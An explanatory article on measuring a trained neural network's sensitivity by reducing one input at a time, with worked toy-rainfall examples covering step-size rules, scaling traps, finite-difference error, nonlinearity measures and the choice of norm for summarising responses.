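# Measuring a trained neural model's sensitivity by small changes to one input: method, norms and pitfalls

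## What does it mean to perturb one input of a trained model?

Input perturbation is a method for studying a trained predictive model without examining its internal workings. An analyst takes an input, changes one of its values by a small amount, leaves the others alone, runs the model again and records how far the prediction moves. Repeating this for each variable over many inputs ranks the variables by how strongly the predictions respond to them. Ecologists have used the method on models of plankton and river fish, biomechanics researchers on models of the soles of feet, and weather researchers on models of monsoon rain. All of these models were neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic that can be inspected but are too long to follow in one's head.

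Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the prediction. Training searches for weights that bring the predictions close to the known answers in a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function f that maps an input vector x = (x_1, …, x_p) to a prediction f(x).

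Because f is fixed, the same x gives the same f(x) every time, provided the analyst has switched off any randomness that served only for training. If the prediction changes after the analyst changes one number in x, that change caused it, because nothing else was different. A farmer who changes the fertiliser and gets a bigger crop, by contrast, has to wonder whether the weather changed too. The results apply only to this f, since retraining the network on other data or with other settings produces a new f, which may respond differently.

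### The procedure

1. Choose N samples, usually observed inputs from a data set.
2. Run the model on each sample and record the predictions.
3. In a copy of each sample, change one input x_j by a chosen amount h, the perturbation, and leave every other value as it was. A perturbation that lowers the input is a reduction.
4. Run the same model on the altered copies.
5. Subtract the original predictions from the new ones and summarise the N differences in one number. Then restore x_j and repeat for the next variable.

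The difference for sample i is the response:

Δ_i = f(x_i1, …, x_ij + h, …, x_ip) − f(x_i1, …, x_ij, …, x_ip)

For a reduction, h is negative. The summary in the last step is usually a norm, a single number for the overall size of the responses. Both the choice of norm and the value of h can change the ranking.

A toy network makes this concrete. Suppose it forecasts tomorrow's rain in millimetres from humidity (x_1), wind speed (x_2) and cloud cover (x_3), each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, a and b, and the weights are invented:

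a = max(0, 10x_1 + 4x_2 − 6)

b = max(0, 5x_3 − 2x_1)

f(x) = a + 2b

On a day with humidity 0.8, wind speed 0.5 and cloud cover 0.6, a = 8 + 2 − 6 = 4 and b = 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, so the forecast is 4 + 2.8 = 6.8 mm. We then lower each input by 0.1, one at a time.

| Reduction | a | b | New forecast (mm) | Response (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity, 0.8 to 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 6.2 | −0.6 |
| Wind speed, 0.5 to 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
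| Cloud cover, 0.6 to 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 5.8 | −1.0 |

Cloud cover ranks first on this day. Humidity ranks second despite carrying the largest weight in the network, because lowering it takes 1.0 mm off the forecast through a and puts 0.4 mm back through b. This offset is easy to miss when reading only the weights, but rerunning the model includes it automatically.

Testing many samples also matters, because the same change can have a different effect on another day. On a drier, calmer day, with humidity at 0.4, wind speed at 0.3 and cloud cover still at 0.6, the sum inside a is negative, so a stays at zero. Lowering the wind speed then has no effect, and lowering humidity by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.4 mm, whereas the same reduction lowered it on the earlier day.

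Statisticians call the response a forward marginal effect. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a single row of the Boston housing data. The number of rooms increases from 6.54 to 7.54, the other twelve inputs stay fixed, and the effect is the change in the predicted house price. Dividing the response by h gives a rate of change, which sensitivity analysts call an elementary effect.

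### Gradients, shuffled inputs and counterfactual explanations

Three other methods resemble this one closely enough that people mix them up.

Each component of the gradient is a local slope, the partial derivative of f with respect to x_j at one input. It is the value Δ_i / h approaches as h shrinks to zero. For a neural network, the chain rule gives this slope exactly, layer by layer, without a second run. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes software that does this for every sample in a data set. In the toy network, the slope for humidity on the first day is 10 − 4 = 6, and 6 × (−0.1) = −0.6, exactly the response in the table. If humidity is lowered by 0.5 instead, the slope predicts a fall of 3.0 mm, but the forecast falls by only 2.0 mm because *a* reaches zero on the way down.

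In their marginal-effects paper, Scholbeck and colleagues want analysts to stop using derivatives altogether, because the slope describes a straight line and the model may be far from that line once the input moves away from its starting point. Their argument is strongest for models built from decision trees, whose predictions jump in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere but a finite change can still catch a jump. For a smooth network and a very small h, there is little practical difference between the two approaches.

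Permutation importance measures the change in a model's error rather than in its prediction. The analyst shuffles the values of x_j among the samples, runs the model again and records how much the error rises. This requires knowing the true outcomes, which the five steps above never use. The error can also fall when the prediction changes. Suppose 6.0 mm of rain actually fell on the first day. The cut in cloud cover lowers the forecast by 1.0 mm, from 6.8 to 5.8, but the error shrinks from 0.8 mm too high to 0.2 mm too low.

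This happens with real models too. In *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities* (2026), shuffling surface pressure raised one network's typical error by 0.57 mm a day, averaged over five shuffles, but other shuffles lowered the error. The paper warns against reading these negative scores as negative physical importance. A response norm is never negative, and it doesn't show whether the change in output improved the forecast.

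For a counterfactual explanation, the analyst chooses a prediction and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. For example, if only one input may change, the smallest change that brings the first day's forecast down to 6 mm is lowering cloud cover by 0.08. This search gives an altered input, whereas the five steps give how much the prediction changes. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore describe counterfactual explanations as the counterpart of marginal effects.

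Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual perturbations are easy to confuse because their names are so similar. In *Deep Learning for Short-Term Precipitation Prediction in Four Major Indian Cities*, Ghosh, Anand and colleagues (2025) use "counterfactual explanations" in their methods section to mean a search for minimal changes, and add that it provides "causal sensitivity analysis". They then lower one input at a time with the others fixed, which is a sound method but is a counterfactual perturbation.

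In that phrase, "counterfactual" means only that the prediction is what the model *would have* produced had it received the altered input, which never occurred. The analyst can find this out with certainty by running the model. The same run can't establish how much rain would have fallen had the air been drier, because on a real drier day the clouds would probably have been different too, and the rerun leaves them unchanged. A claim about the world needs assumptions from outside the model, such as a diagram of which variables cause which.

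### From plankton to rainfall

The idea is much older than neural networks. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the design of laboratory and field experiments, which the statistician Ronald Fisher formalized in the 1920s and 1930s. Once scientists had computer simulations, they could experiment on those instead, and sensitivity analysis developed as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. Its traditional form, called one-factor-at-a-time analysis, was local. Scientists started from one reference setting, changed one input slightly while holding the others fixed, observed the output, and reset that input before changing the next.

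From the 1970s a rival school held that reliable results required varying all the inputs together over wide ranges, because inputs may act in combination. Tarantola and colleagues firmly share this view and evidently regret that it has not prevailed. In their survey of 16,513 publications on sensitivity analysis, only about a fifth used the global methods they favour. They put this down partly to the complexity of those methods and partly to habit. Another reason must be that a one-at-a-time analysis needs few runs, only twenty-one for twenty inputs around one reference setting.

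The five steps fall between the two schools. They change one input at a time, as local analysis does, but start from every observed sample rather than a single reference setting, so the summary covers as much of the input space as the data do.

Neural-network users usually trace their version of this method to ecology. Scardi and Harding (1999), in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*, trained two small networks, one with three inputs and one with twelve, on data from Chesapeake Bay to estimate how much organic matter the bay's drifting algae produce. Both beat the conventional formulas, though only the larger network was really accurate, and the paper included a sensitivity analysis. A later study illustrates the procedure. Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues, including Scardi (2018), in *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy*,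 predicted where a small freshwater fish, *Leucos aula*, lives in the rivers of north-eastern Italy. They scaled the environmental inputs to run from 0 to 1, added random noise of up to 0.3 in either direction to one input, left the others unchanged and recorded the percentage rise in the network's mean squared error. The two most influential inputs were the predicted presence of two other fish species, ahead of elevation, acidity and every other feature of the river.

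This differs slightly from the five-step procedure. The change is random, can raise or lower the input, and is not small, at up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. More importantly, the ecologists measured error. Their method changes the input as a perturbation does but scores the output as permutation importance does, and this combination is still in use. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) defines "input perturbation" by the change in an error metric, although the mathematics it then develops concerns how f changes.

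Others measure the change in the model's prediction. *Development of an interpretable model for foot soft tissue stiffness* (2025) describes a "mean impact value", calculated by raising and lowering each input by 10%, running the trained network on both versions and averaging the difference between the two predictions. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to what its users computed, so it is worth looking for the formula.

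The ecologists Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek made an early comparison of seven methods in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), using networks that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They found partial derivatives the most useful. Perturbation sorted the inputs well but was unstable. The random noise may be part of the reason, since each draw gives a slightly different result. A fixed reduction would remove that source of variation.

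A year later, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) raised a more basic objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*: nobody knows how much each habitat feature matters to trout, so a comparison on trout data cannot show which method is accurate. They repeated the comparison on simulated data with known relationships. The objection seems right, and it also applies to any ranking supported only by experts finding it sensible.

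*Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that people in machine learning don't know enough of this history, and that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. It describes the whole process as a set of connected functions. A learning algorithm turns data and settings into a model, and an explanation method turns the model, some data and its own settings into an explanation. Every method of interpretation then works out how some output of this system depends on some input. For perturbation, the model is f, the data are the N samples, the settings include h and the norm, and the explanation is the ranking. Changing the data or the settings can therefore change the ranking while the model stays the same.

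They give examples to support the charge of missing credit. Much of sensitivity analysis relies on decomposing a function into simpler pieces, a method that goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Machine-learning researchers later redeveloped part of it as "partial dependence", the average prediction at each value of a chosen input. Ablation analysis, in which researchers change an algorithm's settings one after another and watch its performance, closely resembles one-factor-at-a-time analysis. Sensitivity analysts also grouped related inputs for decades before this became common in machine learning. These examples are fair, but there are too few to show how widespread the neglect is. The plankton study was already using the term "sensitivity analysis" in 1999, so the complaint fits machine learning itself better than the sciences that borrowed its networks.

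Sensitivity analysts choose a measure based on whether they want to find the most influential inputs or the inputs they could freeze without loss. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that machine learning has no agreed definition of a feature's true importance, and that scores from different methods are often not comparable. Their broad use of the term "sensitivity analysis" does not solve this problem by itself. The term covers gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations, so calling a result a "sensitivity" does not specify which of them was computed.

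They also concede one difference between the fields. An analyst can reasonably run a simulation built from physical laws on almost any combination of inputs. A machine-learning model is usually trained on data in which the inputs vary together, so for many combinations there was little or no training data.

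## How should the input be reduced, and by how much?

Two analysts who both "reduce humidity slightly" may run different experiments, because the phrase doesn't specify how to calculate the reduction or how large it should be. Ghosh and colleagues reduced their rainfall inputs slightly, but their methods section doesn't state the rule or the step size. Most analysts use one of three rules.

- Subtract a fixed amount d, such as 1 °C: x′ = x − d
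- Subtract a fraction k of the variable's spread: x′ = x − k·s, where s is the standard deviation or the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values)
- Multiply by a factor c: x′ = c·x, where c = 0.9 gives a 10% cut

Subtracting a fixed amount is the easiest reduction to interpret because the amount is in the variable's own unit. The step must match that unit. In an example from Scholbeck and colleagues, removing a kilogram of body weight takes a step of −1 if the model was trained on kilograms and −1,000 if it was trained on grams. The same amount also won't suit every variable. The rainfall data hold surface pressure in pascals and cloud cover as a fraction, so subtracting 1 from each would barely change the pressure but would reduce even full cloud cover to zero.

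The reduction can be set as a fraction of the input's spread, so that it suits the scale of that input. Scholbeck and colleagues list one standard deviation and a percentage of the interquartile range among the possible steps. A whole standard deviation is a large change, so anyone who wants a slight reduction might use a tenth of one.

Either kind of subtraction can produce impossible values. For example, subtracting 1 mm from a dry day gives −1 mm of rain. The analyst can set negative values to zero, but then the dry days don't change, and their responses are zero whatever the model has learned about rain.

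Scaling rainfall by a percentage never makes it negative, and a percentage is easy to report. The foot-tissue study in the previous section raised and lowered its inputs by 10%, but percentage changes suit weather variables much less well.

| Input | Before | After multiplying by 0.9 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on a dry day | 0 mm | 0 mm | No change |
| East–west wind, blowing from the east | −5 m/s | −4.5 m/s | The number rises and the wind weakens |
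| Temperature in Celsius | 27 °C | 24.3 °C | 2.7 degrees cooler |
| The same temperature in kelvin | 300.15 K | 270.1 K | 30 degrees cooler |
| Surface pressure | 100,000 Pa | 90,000 Pa | Like climbing about a kilometre |

The two temperature rows show the same 10% cut to the same air, yet one change is eleven times as large as the other. A scale whose zero means "none of it", such as kelvin, isn't enough to make percentage cuts safe. Weather occupies a narrow range of the kelvin scale, far from zero, so even a modest percentage cut can take the temperature outside that range. Ghosh and colleagues use temperatures in kelvin from June to September, and −3 °C in Mumbai would be unlike anything in their training data.

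For wind, the analyst has to decide whether to reduce the signed value or the wind's strength. Subtracting 0.5 from −5 m/s lowers the number but strengthens the wind. Multiplying the east–west and north–south components by the same factor between 0 and 1 weakens the wind without turning it. The rainfall models also take wind speed as a separate input, which would need to be multiplied by the same factor to stay consistent with the components.

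### The scaling trap

The numbers so far have been in physical units, but analysts usually rescale inputs to similar ranges before feeding them to a network. Code that multiplies a column by 0.9 therefore often acts on scaled values.

Ghosh and colleagues apply robust scaling to every input. The usual version subtracts the median m and divides by the interquartile range s:

z = (x − m) / s

Suppose daily rain is scaled by subtracting its median, 2 mm, and dividing by its interquartile range, 5 mm. A wet day with 12 mm becomes (12 − 2)/5 = 2. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.8, which converts back to 1.8 × 5 + 2 = 11 mm, a reduction of about 8% instead of the intended 10%. A dry day becomes (0 − 2)/5 = −0.4. Multiplying by 0.9 gives −0.36, which converts back to 0.2 mm, so the dry day's rainfall increases.

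| Rain (mm) | Scaled value | Scaled value × 0.9, back in mm | Scaled value − 0.1, back in mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The general formula shows why:

x′ = m + c(x − m)

Multiplying the scaled value moves samples towards the median. Values above the median fall, values below it rise, and values equal to it don't change. About half the samples therefore increase when they should decrease. The analyst has tested the model's response to less variable rain, which is a valid question but not the intended one. The mistake doesn't show in the output, because the code runs normally and the response norm is positive.

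Other scalers have the same problem with a different fixed point. Multiplication pulls values towards the mean if the analyst standardises by subtracting the mean, and towards the minimum if the scaler maps the variable to the range from 0 to 1. The minimum for rain is usually zero, so the code happens to be correct with this second scaler, but it fails when someone reuses it on a data set with another scaler.

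Subtracting a constant from the scaled input also subtracts a constant in physical units. Taking 0.1 from the scaled value removes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 mm from every day, which is the spread rule with k = 0.1. This still leaves the dry day with −0.5 mm. The safest procedure is to convert the input back to physical units, reduce it there, check that the result is possible, and scale it again. A true 10% cut can also be made directly in scaled units with z′ = 0.9z − 0.1m/s, which gives 1.76 for the wet day, or the correct 10.8 mm.

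Subtracting a constant from a log-transformed input reduces the original quantity proportionally. Ghosh and colleagues transform precipitation y to log(1 + y), so subtracting 0.1 on that scale multiplies 1 + y by about 0.905. A day with 12 mm drops to about 10.8 mm, and a dry day drops to about −0.1 mm.

### One cell, one day or the whole field

In the rainfall models, humidity is one entry in the list of variables, but it has a value in every grid cell on each of the seven days a sample covers. The analyst can lower it in one cell on one day, across the map on one day, in one cell throughout the week, or in every cell on every day. Changing a single cell helps the analyst find where the model is sensitive, and changing a single day helps find when. Lowering the whole field measures how the forecast responds to humidity overall, which is probably what most readers take a ranking of variables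 to mean.

The size of the response depends heavily on how many cells are reduced. If a model forecasts from the average humidity of 100 cells, lowering every cell by one point lowers the average by one point, but lowering a single cell by one point lowers it by only 0.01. Ghosh and colleagues' network averages its features over the map shortly before the final layers, so it dilutes a change in one cell in a similar way.

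Lowering every value of the input by a small amount d changes the output by roughly −d times the sum of the separate local slopes. Those slopes can have opposite signs and cancel. If the forecast rises with today's humidity and falls with last Tuesday's, lowering both may barely change the forecast, even if the model uses both heavily.

Shifting every element of an input at once can give a different derivative from shifting one element alone. *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Mikulski and Uhl, 2026) reports this problem in networks trained to satisfy differential equations, which need accurate derivatives. Some of the networks used self-attention, which lets every element of a sequence affect the output for every other. Shifting the whole sequence by one step size gave its collective derivative, not the separate derivative needed at each point. The discrepancy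 was larger than the per-point derivative itself at every step size tested.

A related problem is that, with batch normalisation, changing one sample can alter the prediction for another. This happens because batch normalisation rescales a unit's values using the average and spread of the samples processed together. Mikulski and Uhl avoid this by using stored averages instead. In an ordinary perturbation test, the analyst can avoid it by putting the network in prediction mode.

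Another reason single cells are hard to interpret is that neighbouring cells usually have similar weather. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) warn in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* that this makes it hard to obtain meaningful explanations of gridded models. Lowering humidity in one cell also creates a small dry patch that the real atmosphere would seldom produce.

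Duplicated inputs are easier to overlook. Besides the seven-day sequence, Ghosh and colleagues give their models each variable's values from one, two and three days earlier. The network therefore receives the humidity on day 4 four times, first as the current value and then as a lagged value on days 5, 6 and 7. An analyst who lowers only the current-humidity channel changes one copy and leaves three at the old value, so the model receives two different humidities for the same day.

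Changing one copy of the humidity alone may be acceptable if the question is which channel the network uses, but a claim about the humidity itself requires changing all four copies together. The models also receive day-to-day changes in precipitation. Subtracting the same amount from every day doesn't affect these changes, but a 10% cut shrinks them by 10%, so the analyst should recalculate them after altering the rain.

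### How small is small?

Suppose f is smooth near the sample, and write f′, f″ and f‴ for its first three derivatives with respect to x_j, with the other inputs fixed. A Taylor expansion gives the response to a perturbation h:

Δ = h f′ + (h²/2) f″ + (h³/6) f‴ + …

For a reduction by d, h = −d, so

Δ = −d f′ + (d²/2) f″ − (d³/6) f‴ + …

The f′ term is the response expected from the local slope alone. The f″ term has the same sign whether the input goes up or down, so where the model is curved, a reduction and an equal increase produce responses of different sizes.

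Dividing the response by h gives a one-sided estimate of the slope:

Δ/h = f′ + (h/2) f″ + …

The terms after f′ are truncation error, and the leading one shrinks in proportion to h. Dividing by the step gives the result units of slope but doesn't remove the error due to curvature. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) notes the same limitation in a score for robot-control models. The score divides the change in the robot's planned actions by the size of the change in the model's starting noise.

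A central difference runs the model on both sides of the sample. When we subtract the expansion for −h from the one for +h, the f″ terms cancel:

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h = f′ + (h²/6) f‴ + …

With the central difference, the error shrinks with the square of the step. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, reducing x by 0.1 gives a one-sided estimate of 2.71, while the central difference with the same step gives 3.01. With a step of 0.05, the estimates are 2.8525 and 3.0025. Halving the step roughly halves the one-sided error and quarters the central one. The central difference requires two altered runs per input instead of one.

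*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) says machine-learning researchers seldom use finite differences because their problems can have millions of dimensions, which would require too many runs. For a dozen or so weather variables, the computation is trivial.

A very small h can give the wrong slope because computers store numbers with limited precision, although the formulas, which assume exact arithmetic, favour the smallest h possible. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, and between 4 and 8 neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000048 apart. In the toy network, which forecasts 6.8 mm and has a humidity slope of 6, lowering humidity by 0.0000001 should lower the forecast by 0.0000006 mm. The computer can't represent that exact difference between two numbers near 6.8, so the slope might come out as 0, 4.8 or 9.5, depending on the rounding.

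This is round-off error, and dividing by a tiny h magnifies it. Mikulski and Uhl combine it with the truncation error of the central difference:

E(h) ≈ (h²/6)|f‴| + κ ε |f| / h

Here ε is the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can store (about 0.00000012 in 32-bit arithmetic), and κ is a constant that depends on the calculation. As h shrinks, the left-hand term falls and the right-hand term grows. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the best step:

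h = (3κ ε |f| / |f‴|)^(1/3)

If the input, the output, f‴ and κ are all around 1, the best step is a little under 0.01. For a one-sided difference, the same balance gives a multiple of the square root of ε, or a few ten-thousandths. Mikulski and Uhl checked the theory on a randomly initialised network with four hidden layers by comparing central differences with exact slopes from the chain rule. As expected, the error formed a V, high at both the smallest and largest steps.

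A reduction of 0.1 in a scaled input is therefore large enough that rounding error is not a concern in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding error is a risk if an analyst keeps shrinking the step to approximate the derivative, or runs the model at lower precision. In BF16, a 16-bit format popular in deep learning, the best step in Mikulski and Uhl's test was about 0.3, comparable to the whole range of the input.

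*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports the same limit in a language model running in another 16-bit format, FP16. Over a range of sizes, the disturbance later in the network was almost exactly proportional to the disturbance at the start. Below that range, the later disturbance stayed at about 0.0005, the spacing between neighbouring FP16 numbers at that scale. Dividing this constant value by ever smaller input changes would make the measured sensitivity grow without limit, purely because of rounding.

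Random noise also limits how small the change can be. Power-grid planners face this limit when they use random simulations to estimate how much a little extra generating capacity improves reliability. According to *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (2026), they typically use the smallest step whose effect can be distinguished from the noise, and New York's grid operator uses 100 megawatts. The same rule makes sense for a neural network whenever the predictions or the perturbations contain randomness, as the perturbations did in the river-fish study.

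### Flat stretches and corners

Taylor's formula also assumes that the model curves gently between the original input and the altered one. Neural networks often don't.

A sigmoid unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which saturates, or levels off near 1, when z is large. At z = 6 its slope is only 0.0025. Extending that slope over a reduction of 6 gives a predicted fall of 0.015, but the output actually falls by almost 0.5. A small reduction in z therefore barely changes the output, even though a large one would change it a lot. Ghosh and colleagues' networks contain sigmoid gates, which control how much information the network carries from one day to the next, so their models can have this problem too.

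Other units have corners, such as max(0, x − 1), which has one at x = 1. At x = 1.05 the output is 0.05 and the true local slope is 1. Reducing x by 0.1 crosses the corner, so the output falls by only 0.05, to zero, and the estimated slope is 0.5. Increasing x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.10, which gives the correct slope of 1. The central difference averages the two estimates to 0.75. All three estimates are correct if the step is no larger than 0.05, because neither change then crosses the corner.

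If a study only lowers its inputs, a variable may look half as influential as it would if it were raised, and at x = 0.95 a reduction has no effect. Testing both directions and reporting the results separately takes little extra work and reveals this difference, which averaging them into a central difference would hide.

### Finite steps or derivatives?

These departures from the slope are errors if the analyst wants to estimate the derivative. The response itself is exact, apart from rounding, because the model predicts that much less rain for the altered input.

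Scholbeck and colleagues argue for forward marginal effects, which are changes in the model's output that aren't divided by the size of the input change. Their best argument is that interpreting a derivative still requires a step. To turn a slope into a statement about one more room or one degree less, someone has to multiply it by a step and assume that the model is linear over that step. In one of their illustrations, doing this over a single unit gives an error almost as large as the actual change.

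They also acknowledge that a finite response has its own weakness. It compares only two endpoints and leaves out what happens between them. Lowering the toy network's humidity from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the forecast by 2.0 mm, but the forecast first falls by 2.4 mm, reaching its lowest point at a humidity of 0.4, and then rises. Half the reduction in humidity lowers the forecast by 1.5 mm, not the 1.0 mm one might infer from the total.

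They therefore add a non-linearity measure. It draws a straight line, the secant, between the two endpoints and measures how well the line fits the model along the path. Let t run from 0 at the original input to 1 at the altered one, let f(t) be the prediction along the way, g(t) the straight line, and f̄ the average prediction on the path. For a change in one input,

NLM = 1 − ∫(f(t) − g(t))² dt / ∫(f(t) − f̄)² dt

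with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Readers who know regression will recognise the form of R². A value of 1 means that the path is straight, so half the step gives half the response. At 0 the secant fits no better than a flat line at the average, and below 0 it fits worse. There is no lower limit. (If the prediction doesn't change anywhere along the path, both integrals are zero and the measure is undefined.)

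For the humidity cut of 0.5, the top integral is 0.213 and the bottom one is 0.547, so the measure is 0.61. For the original cut of 0.1, it is exactly 1. For the reduction across the corner of max(0, x − 1), it is 0.2. Computing the measure requires a few extra model runs at points along the path, which the R package *fmeffects* (2023) does automatically. The measure can also be used to choose the step size, by finding the largest step that keeps it above a threshold such as 0.9.

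On the Boston housing data, Scholbeck and colleagues added one room to every district and found that the predicted price rose by an average of $5,430. In one group of 113 districts, the average rise was $6,790 and the average non-linearity measure was 0.93, so it would be fairly safe to expect half a room to produce half the rise in most of those districts.

Pizarroso and colleagues prefer exact derivatives to finite steps because there is no step to choose and the calculation stays at the observed samples instead of moving to inputs that nobody has recorded. Both are real advantages, but their claim that a network that predicts accurately enough will have the same derivatives however it was trained goes too far. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 10. It changes the response to a reduction of 0.1 by at most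 0.02. Finite steps are therefore less affected by small wiggles that a network may have learned from noisy data.

A step can also be so long that it moves the input outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues showed this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on a single input between −5 and 5 with an outcome equal to the input squared plus noise. They then raised the input by 1 for every sample. From starting points above 4, this put the input beyond the training data, and the responses became erratic. The square rises by 11 between 5 and 6, but the forest's prediction barely moves, because past the edge of the data it can only predict values learned near that edge. With a reduction of 1, the same problem would appear for starting points below −4.

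Their remedy is to shorten the step until the altered input is back within the region that the training data cover, or to leave out samples that already lie outside it. They admit that the region's boundary is debatable. The boundary is even harder to determine with several related inputs, because each value can be ordinary on its own even if the combination never occurs in the data.

The finite response seems the better choice when the question is about a reduction that could plausibly occur, and the non-linearity measure shows how far that response generalises. When the model is smooth and the question is about the slope itself, there is little point in approximating the exact derivative with a tiny h.

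### What language models add

Step size can change how inputs compare with each other, as well as the individual numbers. In the toy network, cutting humidity by 0.1 moves the forecast by 0.6 mm and cutting wind speed by 0.1 moves it by 0.4 mm, but cutting either by 0.5 moves it by 2.0 mm. Researchers who study the insides of language models have run into the same problem on a much larger scale, though they usually perturb internal values rather than inputs.

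The most direct evidence comes from Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections in a model that account for a particular behaviour. In one experiment, they added random noise at nine levels, from 0.01 to 5, to the numbers that represent the words in a prompt. At each level, they estimated how much each connection in gpt2-small, an early language model, carried the effect of the noise to the output. The connections they identified as important changed with the noise level, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2.

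Some of that instability probably comes from the rest of the method. The noise is random, the importance scores are approximations, and a cut-off turns small differences in score into the presence or absence of a connection. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the change's size as cleanly as a fixed reduction would. Still, the circuit changed under reasonable changes in noise strength, though researchers might have hoped it would stay the same. Méloux and colleagues also point out that using a different noise strength means asking a different question, so there may be no single correct level.

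A cleaner comparison appears in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026). This experiment altered the internal vectors of Pythia-410M, another small language model, either by turning them or by changing their length, with the overall displacement matched. At a displacement of 1, turning the vectors raised the model's error 42.9 times as much as changing their length. At 10 the ratio was only 2.2. The order stayed the same, but anyone who reported one of those ratios as *the* relative importance of direction would be reporting mostly the step size. (The vectors themselves were about 15 to 25 units long, so 10 was a drastic change.)

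Besides rounding, flat regions in the model's response may make very small perturbations uninformative. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions in which a language model barely reacts to small changes in its internal values, though how little it reacts depends on the direction of the change. A test confined to a plateau would find low sensitivity even if a change reaching just beyond the plateau had a considerable effect, much as with the saturated sigmoid.

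There is a usable middle range in at least some cases. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, disturbed one internal vector at a time in GPT-2-style models while the model completed "The capital of Spain is", and recorded how far its preference for "Madrid" over "London" moved. They compared each response with the one that the local slope predicted:

η = |actual response − predicted response| / |predicted response|

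η mostly stayed below 0.2 over a limited range of disturbance sizes. For larger disturbances, the response was no longer linear. For very small ones, the ratio became unreliable because it divides by a number close to zero. The toy network's humidity cut of 0.5 has an η of 0.33, so it falls outside such a range.

Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the strength of the perturbation and reporting how the results change. This is easy to do for a forecasting model. Testing five sizes of reduction on each of fourteen weather variables takes seventy altered passes through the data, plus the original one. If doubling a reduction roughly doubles the response, the exact size matters little for that variable. Otherwise, readers need to see the size next to the result.

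## How are many changed predictions turned into one number?

Reducing one input on N samples gives N responses, but a ranking needs a single number for each variable. Five summaries are common:

- Signed mean: (Δ_1 + … + Δ_N) / N
- Mean absolute response: (|Δ_1| + … + |Δ_N|) / N
- L2 norm: √(Δ_1² + … + Δ_N²)
- RMS response: √((Δ_1² + … + Δ_N²) / N)
- Maximum: the largest |Δ_i|

All five have the same unit as the prediction. The last four are norms, because they are zero only if every response is zero. The signed mean is not a norm, because positive and negative responses can cancel to zero.

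Suppose an analyst reduces wind speed and surface pressure, one at a time, on the same four days.

| | Wind speed | Surface pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (mm) | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.075 |
| Mean absolute response | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| L2 norm | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| RMS response | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Wind speed ranks first by the mean absolute response, and pressure ranks first by every other measure. Squaring causes the difference. Pressure's single response of 0.3 is smaller than the sum of wind speed's four responses of 0.1, but its square, 0.09, is more than twice the sum of their squares, 0.04. Both rankings are correct. Reducing wind speed changes the forecast more on a typical day, while changing pressure affects it on only one day, but by a lot. Someone who issues flood warnings might care more about that one day.

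The RMS response divided by the mean absolute response measures how concentrated the responses are in a few samples. This ratio is 1 if all responses have the same size, as for wind speed. It reaches √N if only one of the N samples has a nonzero response, as for pressure, where √N = 2.

### The number of samples

The L2 norm grows with the amount of data. If we repeat the four days 100 times, the model doesn't change, but the L2 norms rise tenfold, to 2 mm and 3 mm. The RMS responses stay at 0.1 and 0.15 mm. In general, the L2 norm is √N times the RMS response.

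Within one study this is harmless, because every variable has the same N and the two summaries give the same ranking. It becomes a problem when someone compares norms from two studies, or from two cities, with different numbers of test days. A model tested on 4,000 days will have an L2 norm twice as large as one tested on 1,000 days, even if the two are equally sensitive. The RMS response avoids this problem, so it is better to report.

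Repeating the data doesn't change the maximum either, but adding new days tends to raise it gradually, because each one could produce a larger response.

### Averages that cancel

The Morris method, a quick way of screening many inputs, originally averaged signed elementary effects. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) explains that positive and negative effects can then cancel and mislead analysts about an input's importance. A later version averages the absolute values instead.

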